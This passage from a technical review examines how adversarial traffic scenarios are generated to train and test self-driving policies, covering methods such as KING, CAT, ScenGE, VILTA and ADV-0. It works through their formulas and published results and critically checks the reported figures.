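STRIVE also uses gradients but computes them through a stand-in for the planner, whereas KING runs the actual policy. If the stand-in reacts differently from the planner, the attack may fail. Hanselmann and colleagues add that STRIVE attacked only a simple rule-based planner.

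### Learning a policy for attacking

An attacker trained with reinforcement learning doesn't need a new search for each scene. The attacking car's state usually contains the road layout and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles relative to its own. Its action is a steering and acceleration command. A typical reward at each step is

$$r_{\text{adv}} = w_1\,(\text{reduction in the gap to the ego vehicle}) + w_2\,(\text{collision}) - w_3\,(\text{leaving the road or hitting others})$$

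where the second and third quantities are 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The first term matters early in training, when collisions are too rare to learn from.

The simulator only has to provide states and rewards. The attacker also reacts to the ego vehicle, while a trajectory from KING stays fixed after the search.

The usual failure is mode collapse, in which the attacker keeps repeating one manoeuvre. Suppose cutting in causes a collision in 60% of attempts and sudden braking in 50%, and the attacker cuts in with probability $p$. If training adjusts $p$ through an underlying score, as is usual, the gradient for that score is

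$$p\,(1-p)\,(0.6 - 0.5)$$

This is always positive, so $p$ rises towards 1, and the attacker almost stops braking even though braking works nearly as well. The reward does not favour variety. A common remedy is to add a bonus of $\eta$ times the entropy of the attacker's choices. The best probability for each action is then proportional to $e^{r/\eta}$, where $r$ is that action's success rate. With $\eta = 0.1$, the attacker cuts in 73% of the time and brakes 27% of the time. If the bonus is too large, the attacker chooses almost at random.

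*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different remedy, resetting part of the attacker's network during training to keep the attacker from settling on a poor solution. The method first collects dangerous situations from recordings of real intersections. A language model then writes a program, based on a user's description, that sets up a similar scene in a simple simulator. The attacker trains in these scenes, then its weights are frozen and the ego vehicle trains against it. Scenes in which the ego vehicle escapes go back into the collection.

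Zhang and colleagues report a 30% improvement in obstacle avoidance. But the ego vehicle may learn to exploit patterns in a frozen attacker's behavior, so a newly trained attacker would be a stricter test.

### Steering a model of ordinary traffic

Diffusion models can generate trajectories from noise in the same way as images. Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, trained one on nuPlan, a driving benchmark with 1,500 hours of recorded human driving. The model generates the movements of the ego vehicle and its neighbours together. To make a neighbour dangerous, they define an energy $E(x)$ that is low for risky trajectories $x$ and aim to sample from

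$$p(x) \propto q(x)\, e^{-\beta E(x)}$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under the traffic model. This has the same form as the best response for an adversary that pays a penalty for leaving the traffic prior. The energy replaces the ego vehicle's return, and $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\kappa$.

One of their energies uses the time to collision. For each step $k$ of the planned trajectories, let $t_k$ be the time until the two vehicles would be closest if both kept their velocity, and $d_k$ their distance at that moment. Then

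$$E = -\sum_k \exp\left(-\frac{t_k^2}{2\lambda_t} - \frac{d_k^2}{2\lambda_d}\right)$$

where $\lambda_t$ and $\lambda_d$ set how quickly the risk fades with time and distance. With both set to 4, for example, a pass within 1 metre in 1 second contributes $-0.78$, while the same pass in 4 seconds contributes only $-0.12$.

Minimising this energy directly tends to send the attacker straight at the ego vehicle's current position, which leaves no time to react. Pal and colleagues therefore compare the attacker's position with where the ego vehicle will be slightly later. At 30 metres per second, a lead of one second moves the target 30 metres ahead, so the attacker cuts in far enough ahead that braking may still help.

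The simulation repeats these steps:

1. Feed the map and the recent movements of all vehicles into the traffic model.
2. Start from noise and remove it in 20 steps to obtain trajectories.
3. During the last, low-noise steps, shift the attacker's positions in the direction that lowers the energy.
4. Pass the result to a controller with a bicycle model, which turns it into movements a car can carry out.
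5. Advance the simulation, let the ego vehicle's planner react, and start again.

The planner can be a black box because the gradient passes only through the traffic model. However, developers need many recorded drives to train that model.

Pal and colleagues tested several planners on motorways, where attackers cut in, braked suddenly or did both. The planners often braked late instead of changing lanes early. Pal and colleagues' own planner did better in ordinary traffic but lost more performance under attack, so a high score on a standard benchmark does not guarantee robustness.

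Like $\kappa$, the guidance strength $\beta$ needs tuning, because too high a value makes the movements unrealistic again. The approximation behind line 3 is reliable only near the end of the process, when the main shape of the trajectory has probably settled. Guidance may therefore turn a lane change into a close cut-in more easily than it turns steady driving into a lane change.

*Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) generates scenarios backwards. It sets up an adversarial final state, such as a collision, and uses a model to predict the preceding traffic step by step, back to the beginning. For instance, if a car hits the ego vehicle from the left at 8 metres per second after five seconds, it may have started about 40 metres away. Because the collision is already specified, the model only has to find a plausible approach to it and needs no recorded crashes for training.

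Policies trained on the resulting scenarios had collision rates 20% lower than with earlier methods. The typical weakness of working backwards is that the crash happens only if the ego vehicle follows the reconstructed path. A policy that drives a little more slowly may avoid the crash by accident, as with KING's fixed trajectories.

### Using language models to choose the threat

The methods so far find dangerous movements but have no concept of a pedestrian hidden behind a parked lorry. Language models have read about such situations, but they can't reliably produce movements that a real car could make. Recent systems therefore leave the movements, or at least the final version of them, to other software:

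| System | What the language model decides | What other software decides or enforces |
|---|---|---|
| PCASim | The program that sets up the scene | A learned policy drives the attacker, and curve fitting smooths the trajectories |
| ScenGE | The attacker's type, position and behaviour, the road type and the traffic light | A template makes the scene executable, and an optimiser moves the background traffic |
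| VILTA | Changes to the attacker's planned path, and how risky the situation is | Rules choose the car and the manoeuvre, and a controller makes the path drivable |

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a system called ScenGE. A user describes a harmless scene, such as a car driving round a corner. ScenGE retrieves relevant entries from a collection of 27 traffic rules, 100 driving-test questions and 14 common pre-crash situations. A language model uses them to create one road user who breaks a rule in a believable way, and a program sets up the scene in the CARLA simulator.

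The second stage adds ten background vehicles and picks the four whose movements matter most to the ego vehicle and the attacker. An optimiser changes part of these four vehicles' trajectories so that they come closer to the ego vehicle and block its view of the attacker. Another term in the optimiser's objective keeps their movements smooth. The vehicles then replay these trajectories as a script.

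Across 800 scenarios and three driving policies, ScenGE caused collisions in 82.0% of runs, compared with an average of 50.0% for five other methods. Liu and colleagues describe this difference of 31.96 percentage points as 31.96% more severe collision cases, but it doesn't measure severity. The best of the other methods, ChatScene, also uses a language model and reached 75.1%, about 7 points below ScenGE.

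The collection of rules and the choice of language model had a modest effect. Without the driving-test questions, the collision rate fell to 77.4%, and with GPT-4o instead of the smaller QwQ-32B it was 81.3%. The background traffic made the scenes somewhat harder for LMDrive, a driving system based on a language model. Its driving score fell from 87.7 in harmless scenes to 83.7 with the attacker alone and 80.4 with the background vehicles added. The drop from 83.7 to 80.4 is uncertain because the standard deviations in the attacked scenes are about 5 points.

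There is more evidence that these scenarios are realistic than for most methods. Thirty licensed drivers rated the plausibility of videos of the scenarios at 4.77 out of 5 on average. Liu and colleagues also recreated two scenarios on a closed road, 15 times each. In 11 runs of the first, a real automated vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction, and in 9 runs of the second, it failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn.

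They also trained a policy on ScenGE scenarios from eight routes per traffic situation and tested it on the other two routes. The policy collided in 3.1% of runs, compared with 4.3% when trained on ChatScene scenarios and 13.5% to 21.6% when trained on those from the other four methods. They describe the 3.1% as a reduction in the text, but their table lists it as the collision rate after training. The table doesn't include the policy's rate before training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

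*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) brings the language model into the training loop. The system uses a rule to select the car nearest the ego vehicle and a manoeuvre that suits that car's position. For example, a car ahead in the same lane brakes suddenly, and one in the lane to the left cuts in. The system predicts an ordinary path for the selected car from its current speed and turn rate, and blends this path with points on the map. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that accepts both images and text, then edits the path to make it more dangerous. The system smooths the edited path, blends its beginning with the ordinary one to prevent a sudden jerk, and passes it to a controller that keeps the motion within the car's limits.

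Editing an existing path worked better than asking the model for a new one. In 100 sampled cases, the edited paths came closer to the ego vehicle than in ordinary driving, while the new paths were varied but came no closer.

Chen and colleagues trained their policy in one CARLA town and tested it there and in two others. They compared it with CAT, an earlier training method that takes its attacks from a motion-prediction model, and with VLM-RL, which trains without an adversary. The table averages their crash rates over the three towns:

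| Training method | Crash rate under VILTA's attacks | Crash rate in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL | 48% | 25% |
| CAT | 57% | 29% |
| VILTA | 34% | 21% |

The first column favours VILTA because its policy had trained against the same kind of attack. The differences in normal traffic are small, and judging by the published figures, each of the three runs probably had only about ten drives per town. Another measure reverses the order. In normal traffic in the third town, both policies crashed in 23% of drives, but VILTA's had 11 collisions per kilometre and CAT's had 0.75. Training with VILTA prepares a policy for VILTA's own attacks, but its wider benefit remains unproven.

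### Rendering the attack for cameras and lidar

A planner that receives the positions of other vehicles can train directly on trajectories, but an end-to-end network needs sensor data that match those trajectories. CARLA can render every scene from scratch, though its images look artificial. Recorded data look real but show the cars in their original positions.

AdvSim edits the lidar recording by deleting the laser points that belong to the moved car and filling the gap with simulated background. It then inserts simulated points at the car's new position and removes the points for anything the car now hides. Editing the lidar data matters because some failures begin in perception. In the attacked scenes, one system's average precision at detecting vehicles fell from 81.7% to 72.7%, so its planning problems came partly from missing or misplacing other cars.

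*Challenger* generates dangerous traffic scenarios as photorealistic camera video. It refines candidate manoeuvres over several rounds, using a physical model to discard impossible ones and a score that favours realistic but dangerous behaviour and accounts for how well the video generator can render each trajectory. The generator then produces video from all the vehicle's cameras, based on scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The videos show cut-ins, sudden lane changes, tailgating and cars entering the blind spot. They significantly raised the collision rates of several end-to-end networks, and scenarios that caused one network to fail often caused others to fail too.

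Visual errors in generated video, such as a car that changes shape between frames, can also make the driving network fail. To check whether a failure comes from these errors or from the dangerous manoeuvre, a tester can render the original, harmless trajectory with the same generator. If the network drives badly there too, the video is the cause.

### Comparing the methods

KING has the best evidence for a team with a simulator and an imitation-learning policy, because training on its scenarios halved collisions in tests that it didn't generate. Learned traffic models are a better choice when realism matters more than the number of failures found. Language models are most useful for suggesting kinds of threat that developers haven't thought of. The speeds in the table come from different hardware and tasks, so they are only roughly comparable.

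| Approach | Needs | Speed | Realism | Evidence that training on the output helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-and-error search (AdvSim) | Repeated runs of the driving system | About 4 GPU minutes per scenario | Physically possible, but no traffic prior | Collisions in its own scenes fell from 32.0% to 17.7%, mostly matched by hard recorded scenes |
| Gradients through a vehicle model (KING, SAGA) | A motion model with gradients | Up to 3 GPU minutes per scenario for KING | As above; a rule-based driver failed in about 20% of KING's scenarios | KING: collisions in hand-written scenarios fell from 17.5% to 8.1% |
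| Reinforcement learning (PCASim) | Rewards from many simulated drives | Slow to train, fast to use | Depends on the reward | 30% better obstacle avoidance, by its developers' measure |
| Guided traffic models (STRIVE, guided diffusion) | Recorded traffic and a trained model | 20 denoising steps per plan for guided diffusion | Close to recorded driving if guidance is weak | Pal and colleagues used guided diffusion to test planners |
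| Backward prediction (Adv-BMT) | Recorded traffic, but no crashes | One backward prediction per scenario | Approach learned from recorded driving | Collision rates 20% lower than with earlier methods |
| Language model with a motion model (ScenGE, VILTA) | A language model and a simulator | Adds language-model calls to the simulation | 4.77 out of 5 from drivers for ScenGE | VILTA: clear gain under its own attacks, small or mixed in normal traffic |
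| Generated video (Challenger) | Recorded camera data and a video generator | Adds video generation to the trajectory search | Photorealistic images | Its developers present it as a testing tool |

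## Training the driving policy while the adversary adapts

A fixed set of dangerous scenarios becomes less useful as the policy learns from it. Once the policy learns to slow down earlier, fixed attacks like KING's trajectories may no longer cause a crash, although a slightly later cut-in still might. The policy may also memorise the scenarios, since the attacking car moves the same way every time.

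The alternative is to regenerate the scenarios during training and aim each attack at the policy's latest behaviour. PGD training does the same for images by computing new adversarial changes for every batch. But regeneration needs a fast generator. KING takes up to three GPU minutes per scenario, so generating attacks for 10,000 training drives could take 500 GPU hours.

Researchers often call this closed-loop adversarial training, but the attacker adapts between drives rather than during them. In the two main methods, CAT and ADV-0, the attacker chooses its path before each drive and follows it whatever the ego vehicle does.

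### CAT

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, made regeneration fast by choosing among ready-made paths instead of optimising a new one. They took 500 nine-second scenes with complex interactions from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, and replayed them in the open-source simulator MetaDrive. In each scene, a car that Waymo had labelled as relevant to the ego vehicle becomes the attacker. A training drive goes as follows:

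1. Pick a recorded scene at random and keep its first second.
2. Give that second and the map to DenseTNT, a network that predicts traffic. It proposes 32 paths for the attacker over the next eight seconds, each with a probability.
3. Retrieve the ego vehicle's last five paths through the same scene.
4. Compare each proposed path with each ego path and note the step at which the two cars would first touch.
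5. Score the proposed paths and give the attacker the one with the highest score.
6. Run the policy against this attacker, update it with ordinary reinforcement learning, and store its new path.

The score of proposed path $i$ is

$$s_i = p_i \sum_{j=1}^{5} q_j\, c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0.99^{k} & \text{if the cars first touch at step } k \\ 0 & \text{if they never touch} \end{cases}$$

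Here $p_i$ is the path's probability in ordinary traffic, and $q_j$ is the probability that the policy drives ego path $j$. The factor $0.99^k$ gives later collisions less weight because predictions become less certain with time.

The table works this out for three paths with invented probabilities, ten steps per second and equal weights of 0.2 for the five ego paths:

| Attacker's path | Probability | Ego paths hit | First contact | Score |
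|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight on | 60% | None | None | 0 |
| Turns across the ego vehicle's lane | 20% | 1 of 5 | 6 seconds | 0.022 |
| Cuts in | 5% | 4 of 5 | 2 seconds | 0.033 |

The attacker cuts in, although turning is four times as likely in ordinary traffic. If the policy then learns to brake for cut-ins, cutting in would hit only one of its recent paths. The score for cutting in drops to 0.008, and the attacker switches to the turn.

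Zhang and colleagues compute $q_j$ by multiplying the probabilities of all the actions along the ego path. Over 80 steps, this can give one path nearly all the weight. A path whose actions are on average 10% more probable than another's gets about 2,000 times the weight. Anyone who reimplements the method should therefore check these weights or weight the five paths equally.

The score follows from the driving game under two assumptions. The first is that a crash gives the lowest return, because the policy always heads for its destination and a crash ends the drive. The adversary then has to find the most probable traffic given a crash, and Bayes' rule splits this probability into the formula's three factors. The second assumption, which the split requires, is that the ego vehicle reacts to the attacker but the attacker doesn't react to the ego vehicle.

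The first assumption holds only approximately. By default, MetaDrive deducts one point for a collision and ten for leaving the road, and adds points for progress. A crash just before the destination therefore only slightly lowers the return.

Zhang and colleagues compared CAT's attacks with those of other methods in 100 scenes. They tested the attacks against a simple rule-based driver and a policy already trained on recorded traffic. The other methods included M2I, a prediction model that they adapted for attacks.

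| Source of the traffic | Collisions, rule-based driver | Collisions, trained policy | Seconds per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 34% | 14% | Not given |
| M2I | 41% | 19% | 0.41 |
| STRIVE | 82% | 66% | 153.10 |
| CAT, one ego path | 71% | 62% | 0.66 |
| CAT, five ego paths | 86% | 69% | 3.34 |

For 10,000 scenes, STRIVE would need almost 18 days and CAT with five ego paths about nine hours. CAT would probably take less time in actual training, which produces the ego paths anyway. The timing test seems to have repeated the whole procedure to collect them, since CAT took five times as long with five paths as with one.

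### Fixed and regenerated attacks compared

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on 400 scenes with TD3, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested them on the other 100. One group trained on a fixed set of attacks that the researchers had generated beforehand. Another trained against a rule-based attacker whose path passes through points on the ego vehicle's route.

| Training scenarios | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, CAT attacks | Route completed, recorded traffic |
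|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Fixed set of attacks | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| Regenerated attacks | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

The results in recorded traffic are the fairer test, because the policies in the last row had trained against CAT's attacks. Regenerating the attacks lowered the crash rate by 3.7 percentage points compared with using the fixed set, and the policies also completed more of the route. Training against rule-based attacks also reduced crashes, but it made the policy so cautious that it completed ten percentage points less of its route than after ordinary training.

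This comparison overstates the benefit of regeneration, because the two sets of attacks also had different targets. Zhang and colleagues aimed the fixed attacks at the recorded human driver's path and the regenerated ones at the policy's paths. A fixed set aimed at a partly trained policy would have been a stronger baseline. Their results under attack may also contain a copying error, since the route completion and standard deviation (63.48% ± 1.46%) are identical for training on recorded traffic and training on the fixed set.

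### The limits of attacking through collisions

*SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2025) criticises CAT for counting only collisions as dangerous, which ignores attacks that force the ego vehicle to brake hard or swerve. It adds that CAT's attackers often drive straight at the ego vehicle without trying to avoid it, and can't respond to what it does.

Their method, SEAL, keeps CAT's 32 candidate paths but scores each one on two predictions:

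$$f_{\text{coll}} = e^{-d/8}, \qquad f_{\text{diff}} = 1 - e^{-D/8}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest distance between the two cars, and $D$ is the distance between the ego vehicle's positions in this drive and the previous one, summed over all steps. A network predicts both scores before the drive, and the attacker takes the path with the highest total. Shortly before the expected moment of greatest danger, the attacker switches to a learned policy that can react to the ego vehicle. This policy combines short manoeuvres learned from simulated drives that ended in collisions or near misses.

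With distances in metres, $f_{\text{coll}}$ is 0.78 for a pass at 2 metres and 0.14 for a pass at 16 metres, so it separates close passes from distant ones well. However, $f_{\text{diff}}$ saturates quickly. If the ego vehicle's path shifts by half a metre on average over 80 steps, $D$ is 40 and $f_{\text{diff}}$ is already 0.99, so a mild change of speed counts almost as much as a violent swerve.

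Stoler and colleagues report that policies trained with SEAL succeeded over 20% more often than those trained with earlier methods. They tested on attacks from several generators and on difficult real scenes, which gives better evidence than testing only on SEAL's own attacks.

### ADV-0

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, which first appeared in March 2026, presents ADV-0. ADV-0 uses the same simulator, source of scenes and prediction network as CAT, but its attacker aims to lower the policy's whole return. The policy earns 10 points for reaching the destination and loses 10 for crashing or leaving the road. The return also includes progress, so the attacker can succeed without causing a collision, for example by making the ego vehicle stall at an intersection.

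CAT always chooses from the paths that the original prediction network proposes. As the policy improves, fewer of these paths are dangerous. ADV-0 therefore keeps training the network, here called the generator, to propose more damaging paths:

1. After every five policy updates, take a batch of 32 recorded scenes.
2. Let the generator propose 32 paths for the attacker in each scene.
3. Estimate the return of the policy against each path, using the ego vehicle's last five paths through the scene.
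4. Form pairs of proposed paths whose estimated returns differ by more than 5 points and which lie more than 2 metres apart.
5. Update the generator so that the more damaging path in each pair becomes more likely, and repeat with new batches.
6. Return to training the policy. For each drive, draw one of the generator's paths at random, with higher probability for those with lower estimated returns.

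Simulating every candidate in line 3 would take 1,024 drives per batch. ADV-0 instead uses a geometric proxy, which moves one rectangle along the stored ego path and another along the proposed attack path, and adds up the ego vehicle's progress. The calculation stops when the rectangles overlap, when the ego vehicle has covered 95% of its route, or when it is more than 10 metres to the side of its lane. The proxy then adds or subtracts 10 points, depending on which of these ended the calculation. If the policy has never driven a scene, one drive in recorded traffic supplies the first ego path.

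The proxy treats the ego vehicle as if it would repeat an old path regardless of the new attack. To measure the resulting error, the developers simulated 12,800 candidate attacks against policies at different stages of training. When two attacks differed by more than 5 points in true return, the proxy put them in the right order 80% of the time. It picked the most damaging of the 32 candidates in 61% of cases. The table shows what happened when different rules chose the attack:

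| Attack chosen by | Ego vehicle's return | Crashes | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the traffic prior | 43.2 | 31% | 7% |
| Collisions only | 34.6 | 57% | 8% |
| Geometric proxy | 29.9 | 51% | 21% |
| Full simulation | 27.6 | 54% | 23% |

Attacks chosen only to cause collisions produce the most crashes, but attacks chosen with the proxy lower the return further because they include some that make the policy fail in other ways. Replacing the proxy with full simulation during training would have lowered the policy's final crash rate only from 24.0% to 23.7%.

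Line 5 uses preference learning, a technique from the training of language models on human judgements. Let $y_+$ be the more damaging path in a pair and $y_-$ the other. $G$ is the current generator and $G_0$ a frozen copy of the original, which serves as the traffic prior. The loss for the pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(0.05\left[\log\frac{G(y_+)}{G_0(y_+)} - \log\frac{G(y_-)}{G_0(y_-)}\right]\right)$$

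where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, without which training would favour the less damaging path.) At the start $G$ equals $G_0$, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of $y_+$ relative to $y_-$.

The comparison with $G_0$ is meant to prevent the generator from drifting into unrealistic driving, but the factor of 0.05 makes this constraint very weak. For $\sigma$ to reach 0.9, the bracket must reach 44, which means the odds of $y_+$ over $y_-$ must grow by a factor of $e^{44}$. The low learning rate and the limited number of updates probably do more to keep the generator close to ordinary traffic.

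### The sampling temperature

For each training drive, ADV-0 draws candidate $k$ with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\hat J_k/\kappa}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\hat J_j/\kappa}}$$

where $\hat J_k$ is the estimated return. The temperature $\kappa$ plays the same role as the penalty strength in the driving game. With three candidates and illustrative returns of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the probabilities are:

| Estimated return | $\kappa = 0.1$ | $\kappa = 0.5$ | $\kappa = 5$ |
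|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 15% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 26% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 59% | 36% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the policy almost always meets the worst case, while at 5, sampling is nearly uniform. The developers found that 0.1 worked best. Temperatures closer to zero gave worse policies, which they attributed to the attacker overwhelming the policy early in training. AlignADV, a later method, aims to match attacks to the policy's skill.

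Copying the value of 0.1 would be risky because its effect depends on the scale of the returns. Returns in these experiments are typically around 40, and one metre of progress is worth about one point. If the formula uses these returns directly, a one-point difference makes the worse candidate $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely. The draw would then be almost the same at 0.1 as at zero, which is hard to reconcile with the reported difference. The code may rescale the returns first, but it isn't public. A safer way to set $\kappa$ is to record how often training draws the worst candidate and adjust the temperature until that share looks reasonable.

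The formula also leaves out the probability of each path in ordinary traffic, which CAT includes as $p_i$. Omitting it is correct if the 32 candidates are random draws from the generator, because common paths then appear more often. But DenseTNT usually spreads its proposals over different destinations, so a very rare manoeuvre can be as likely to appear in the list as a common one. The sampling rule then makes unusual driving more frequent than intended.

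### Results for ADV-0

The main experiment trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms and five random seeds each. The algorithms were PPO, GRPO, SAC, TD3, and versions of PPO and SAC that limit safety violations explicitly. Each policy trained on 400 recorded scenes and then drove 100 others in five kinds of traffic. SAGE is another attack generator, which balances danger against realism and which none of the policies had trained against. The table gives crash rates averaged over all algorithms and seeds:

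| Test traffic | ADV-0 | ADV-0 without preference learning | CAT | Rule-based attacks | Recorded traffic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 15.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 20.1% | 20.9% |
| ADV-0 attacks | 28.9% | 31.7% | 33.2% | 33.1% | 37.4% |
| CAT attacks | 27.1% | 29.9% | 31.3% | 31.1% | 36.8% |
| SAGE attacks | 26.3% | 27.0% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 33.9% |
| Rule-based attacks | 21.7% | 23.9% | 26.1% | 27.9% | 31.0% |
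| Mean | 24.0% | 25.8% | 27.9% | 28.7% | 32.0% |

ADV-0 has the lowest crash rate in every row, even against CAT's attacks, which CAT's policies trained on. Its mean crash rate is 3.9 points below CAT's. About half of that reduction comes from attacking the whole return and half from updating the generator.

Updating the generator helped TD3 much more than the other five algorithms, so the averages overstate how general the gain is. The mean crash rate fell from 31.4% to 25.5% with TD3, but by only about one point on average with the others. TD3 is also an exception in ordinary recorded traffic, where its ADV-0 policies crashed more often than its CAT policies (18.7% of scenes versus 16.0%).

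Another experiment tests regeneration more directly than CAT's experiment did. The developers formed the preference pairs once, using the initial policy, trained the generator on them for as long as in ADV-0, and then froze it. Policies trained against this frozen generator crashed in 37.8% of test drives, compared with 25.5% for ADV-0 and 34.4% for training on recorded traffic alone. Training against a generator specialised to an early policy can therefore be worse than training without an adversary. The experiment used only TD3, the algorithm that benefited most from updating the generator, so the gap may be smaller with other algorithms.

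Even the best policies are far from ready for real roads. They crashed in about 16% of ordinary replayed scenes and completed only 74% of the route on average. A car that repeats the recorded human drive never crashes in these scenes. Some of the crashes may be artefacts of log replay. A simple rule-based driver crashed in 19% of replayed scenes.

ADV-0 can also improve a planner that has already learned from recorded human driving. The developers fine-tuned two such planners, PlanTF, which scores several possible trajectories, and SMART, which builds a trajectory piece by piece:

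| Planner | Mean crash rate before | Mean crash rate after | Recorded traffic before | Recorded traffic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 35.7% | 26.3% | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| SMART | 39.6% | 30.5% | 25.5% | 23.0% |

The improvement in recorded traffic is only 2 to 2.5 points, so most of the benefit appears under attack. The experiment also lacks a control with the same fine-tuning in ordinary traffic. That might have produced part of the gain, because the fine-tuning used reinforcement learning with a detailed reward for each planned trajectory. In the KING experiments, training in ordinary traffic alone removed almost half of the crashes in the adversarial test scenes.

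To test the policies without generated attacks, the developers searched 500 further Waymo scenes for very short times to collision, hard braking and other rare events. With reactive traffic, ADV-0 policies had near misses in 63% of these drives, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for training on recorded traffic. They also moved more smoothly. But each of the four event categories includes only about 16 to 37 of the 500 scenes.

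The near-miss rate also excludes drives that end in a collision, so a policy could lower it by crashing more often. The results for these scenes don't include a crash rate. The longer times to collision suggest safer driving, but anyone who repeats this test should also report crashes.

Updating the generator slows training, but not prohibitively. On two professional GPUs, a million simulation steps took 4.0 hours with CAT, 4.5 hours with ADV-0's sampling alone and 5.9 hours with preference learning. For algorithms other than TD3, sampling alone provides most of the benefit, so it is a sensible place to start.

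### The generalisation bound

The developers also prove a lower bound on how well the policy performs in real traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, V_{\max} \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, G_0)}$$

Here $J_{\text{adv}}$ is the policy's expected return against the adversary, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value of a state. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, averaged over scenes, measures how far the generator has moved from the traffic prior. Intuitively, a policy that does well against the adversary must also do well in real traffic if the two kinds of traffic are similar.

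The experiments use a discount factor of 0.99, so the fraction equals 140 and the penalty is 140 times $V_{\max}$ times the square root of the divergence. Two returns cannot differ by more than $2V_{\max}$, so the bound is uninformative once the divergence exceeds $(2/140)^2$, or about 0.0002.

The developers report a "KL drift" of 0.27 after two million steps, more than 1,000 times that limit. If this drift is the divergence in the bound, the penalty is 73 times $V_{\max}$. But it may measure something else, because they don't define the term and they also report a drift of 0.11 for CAT, which never updates its generator.

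The bound is even weaker in practice because $V_{\max}$ is large. The proof sets it to the largest reward in one step divided by $1-\gamma$. Reaching the destination earns 10 points, which makes $V_{\max}$ at least 1,000, while the trained policies have average returns of about 45. The divergence would have to be around 0.0000001 for the bound to guarantee even a return above zero.

A tighter bound is possible, because the proof allows for traffic that changes at every step, whereas ADV-0's attacker chooses one path per drive. The expected return is then simply an average over paths, which gives

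$$J_{\text{real}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{adv}} - (J_{\max} - J_{\min}) \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, G_0)}$$

where $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible returns for a drive. With a divergence of 0.27, the penalty is 37% of that range. If returns lie between −10 and 70, the guarantee is 29 points below the return against the adversary. That is still a large loss from an average of about 45, but the bound is no longer empty.

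Both bounds assume that real traffic behaves like the traffic prior, so they don't cover the rare events it misses, which are the main reason for adversarial training. The penalty is also smallest when the generator equals the prior, so the bounds would favour training in ordinary traffic with no adversary. The case for ADV-0 therefore depends on its test results.

The developers also prove that the contest between policy and adversary converges to a Nash equilibrium, but only if both players find their exact best response at every update. Real training does not meet that condition, but none of five runs diverged within two million steps.

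## Keeping scenarios solvable and matched to the policy's skill

CAT and ADV-0 give the attacking car a damaging path without checking whether the ego vehicle could have escaped. Some of their scenarios may therefore be unsolvable, meaning the ego vehicle has no feasible way to drive through them safely. Others may be solvable but far too hard or too easy for the policy at its current stage of training.

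### What a policy learns from an unavoidable crash

An unavoidable crash leaves the policy without a gradient only if every action earns exactly the same return. In practice the returns often differ slightly, and the policy can learn the wrong behaviour from these differences. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, a 10-point crash penalty lowers the return by 8.2 points if the crash is two seconds away, but by only 6.7 points if it is four seconds away. Training then favours anything that postpones the crash, such as driving very slowly.

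Stopping altogether can also become the best choice. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at an intersection, and entering it leads to an unavoidable crash in a fraction $u$ of training drives. ADV-0 awards 10 points for arriving and deducts 10 for crashing. Ignoring the points for progress, entering earns an average of

$$10(1-u) - 10u = 10 - 20u$$

while waiting forever earns nothing. Waiting is therefore better once $u$ exceeds 50%. With a crash penalty of 100 points, the threshold drops to 9%. If the crashes were avoidable, the policy could learn to enter carefully and give way, and it would keep most of the 10 points.

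Unavoidable crashes are very rare in real traffic, so a policy that waits has learned from training scenarios that overstate how often such crashes happen. Liu and Feng warn that overestimating the probability of dangerous behaviour can make decisions too conservative, while underestimating it can lead to unexpected failures.

Few experiments directly measure how unsolvable scenarios affect training. Mei and colleagues, who developed the training method AlignADV, write that such scenarios reduce route completion and efficiency in normal traffic and can make training collapse. They cite a 2026 paper by Feng, Zhu and colleagues in *Nature Communications*. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), which appears to describe the same research, reports that a vehicle's safety performance improved by 90% at the university's test facility after training on near misses as well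 as crashes.

Near misses are useful partly because the ego vehicle got through them, which shows that they are solvable. They occur about a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated testing. But the university's account gives no separate result for unavoidable crashes, so the 90% figure doesn't show how much harm those crashes do.

The over-caution that rule-based attacks caused in the CAT experiments is only indirect evidence, because nobody measured how many of those attacks were unsolvable.

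### A cut-in at 15 metres per second

A simple calculation shows where solvable scenarios end. The ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s when another car cuts in ahead at a steady 10 m/s, so the gap closes at $v = 5$ m/s. With a reaction time $t_r$ of 0.5 seconds and braking $a$ of 6 m/s², the ego vehicle needs a gap of at least

$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 2.5 + 2.1 = 4.6 \text{ metres}$$

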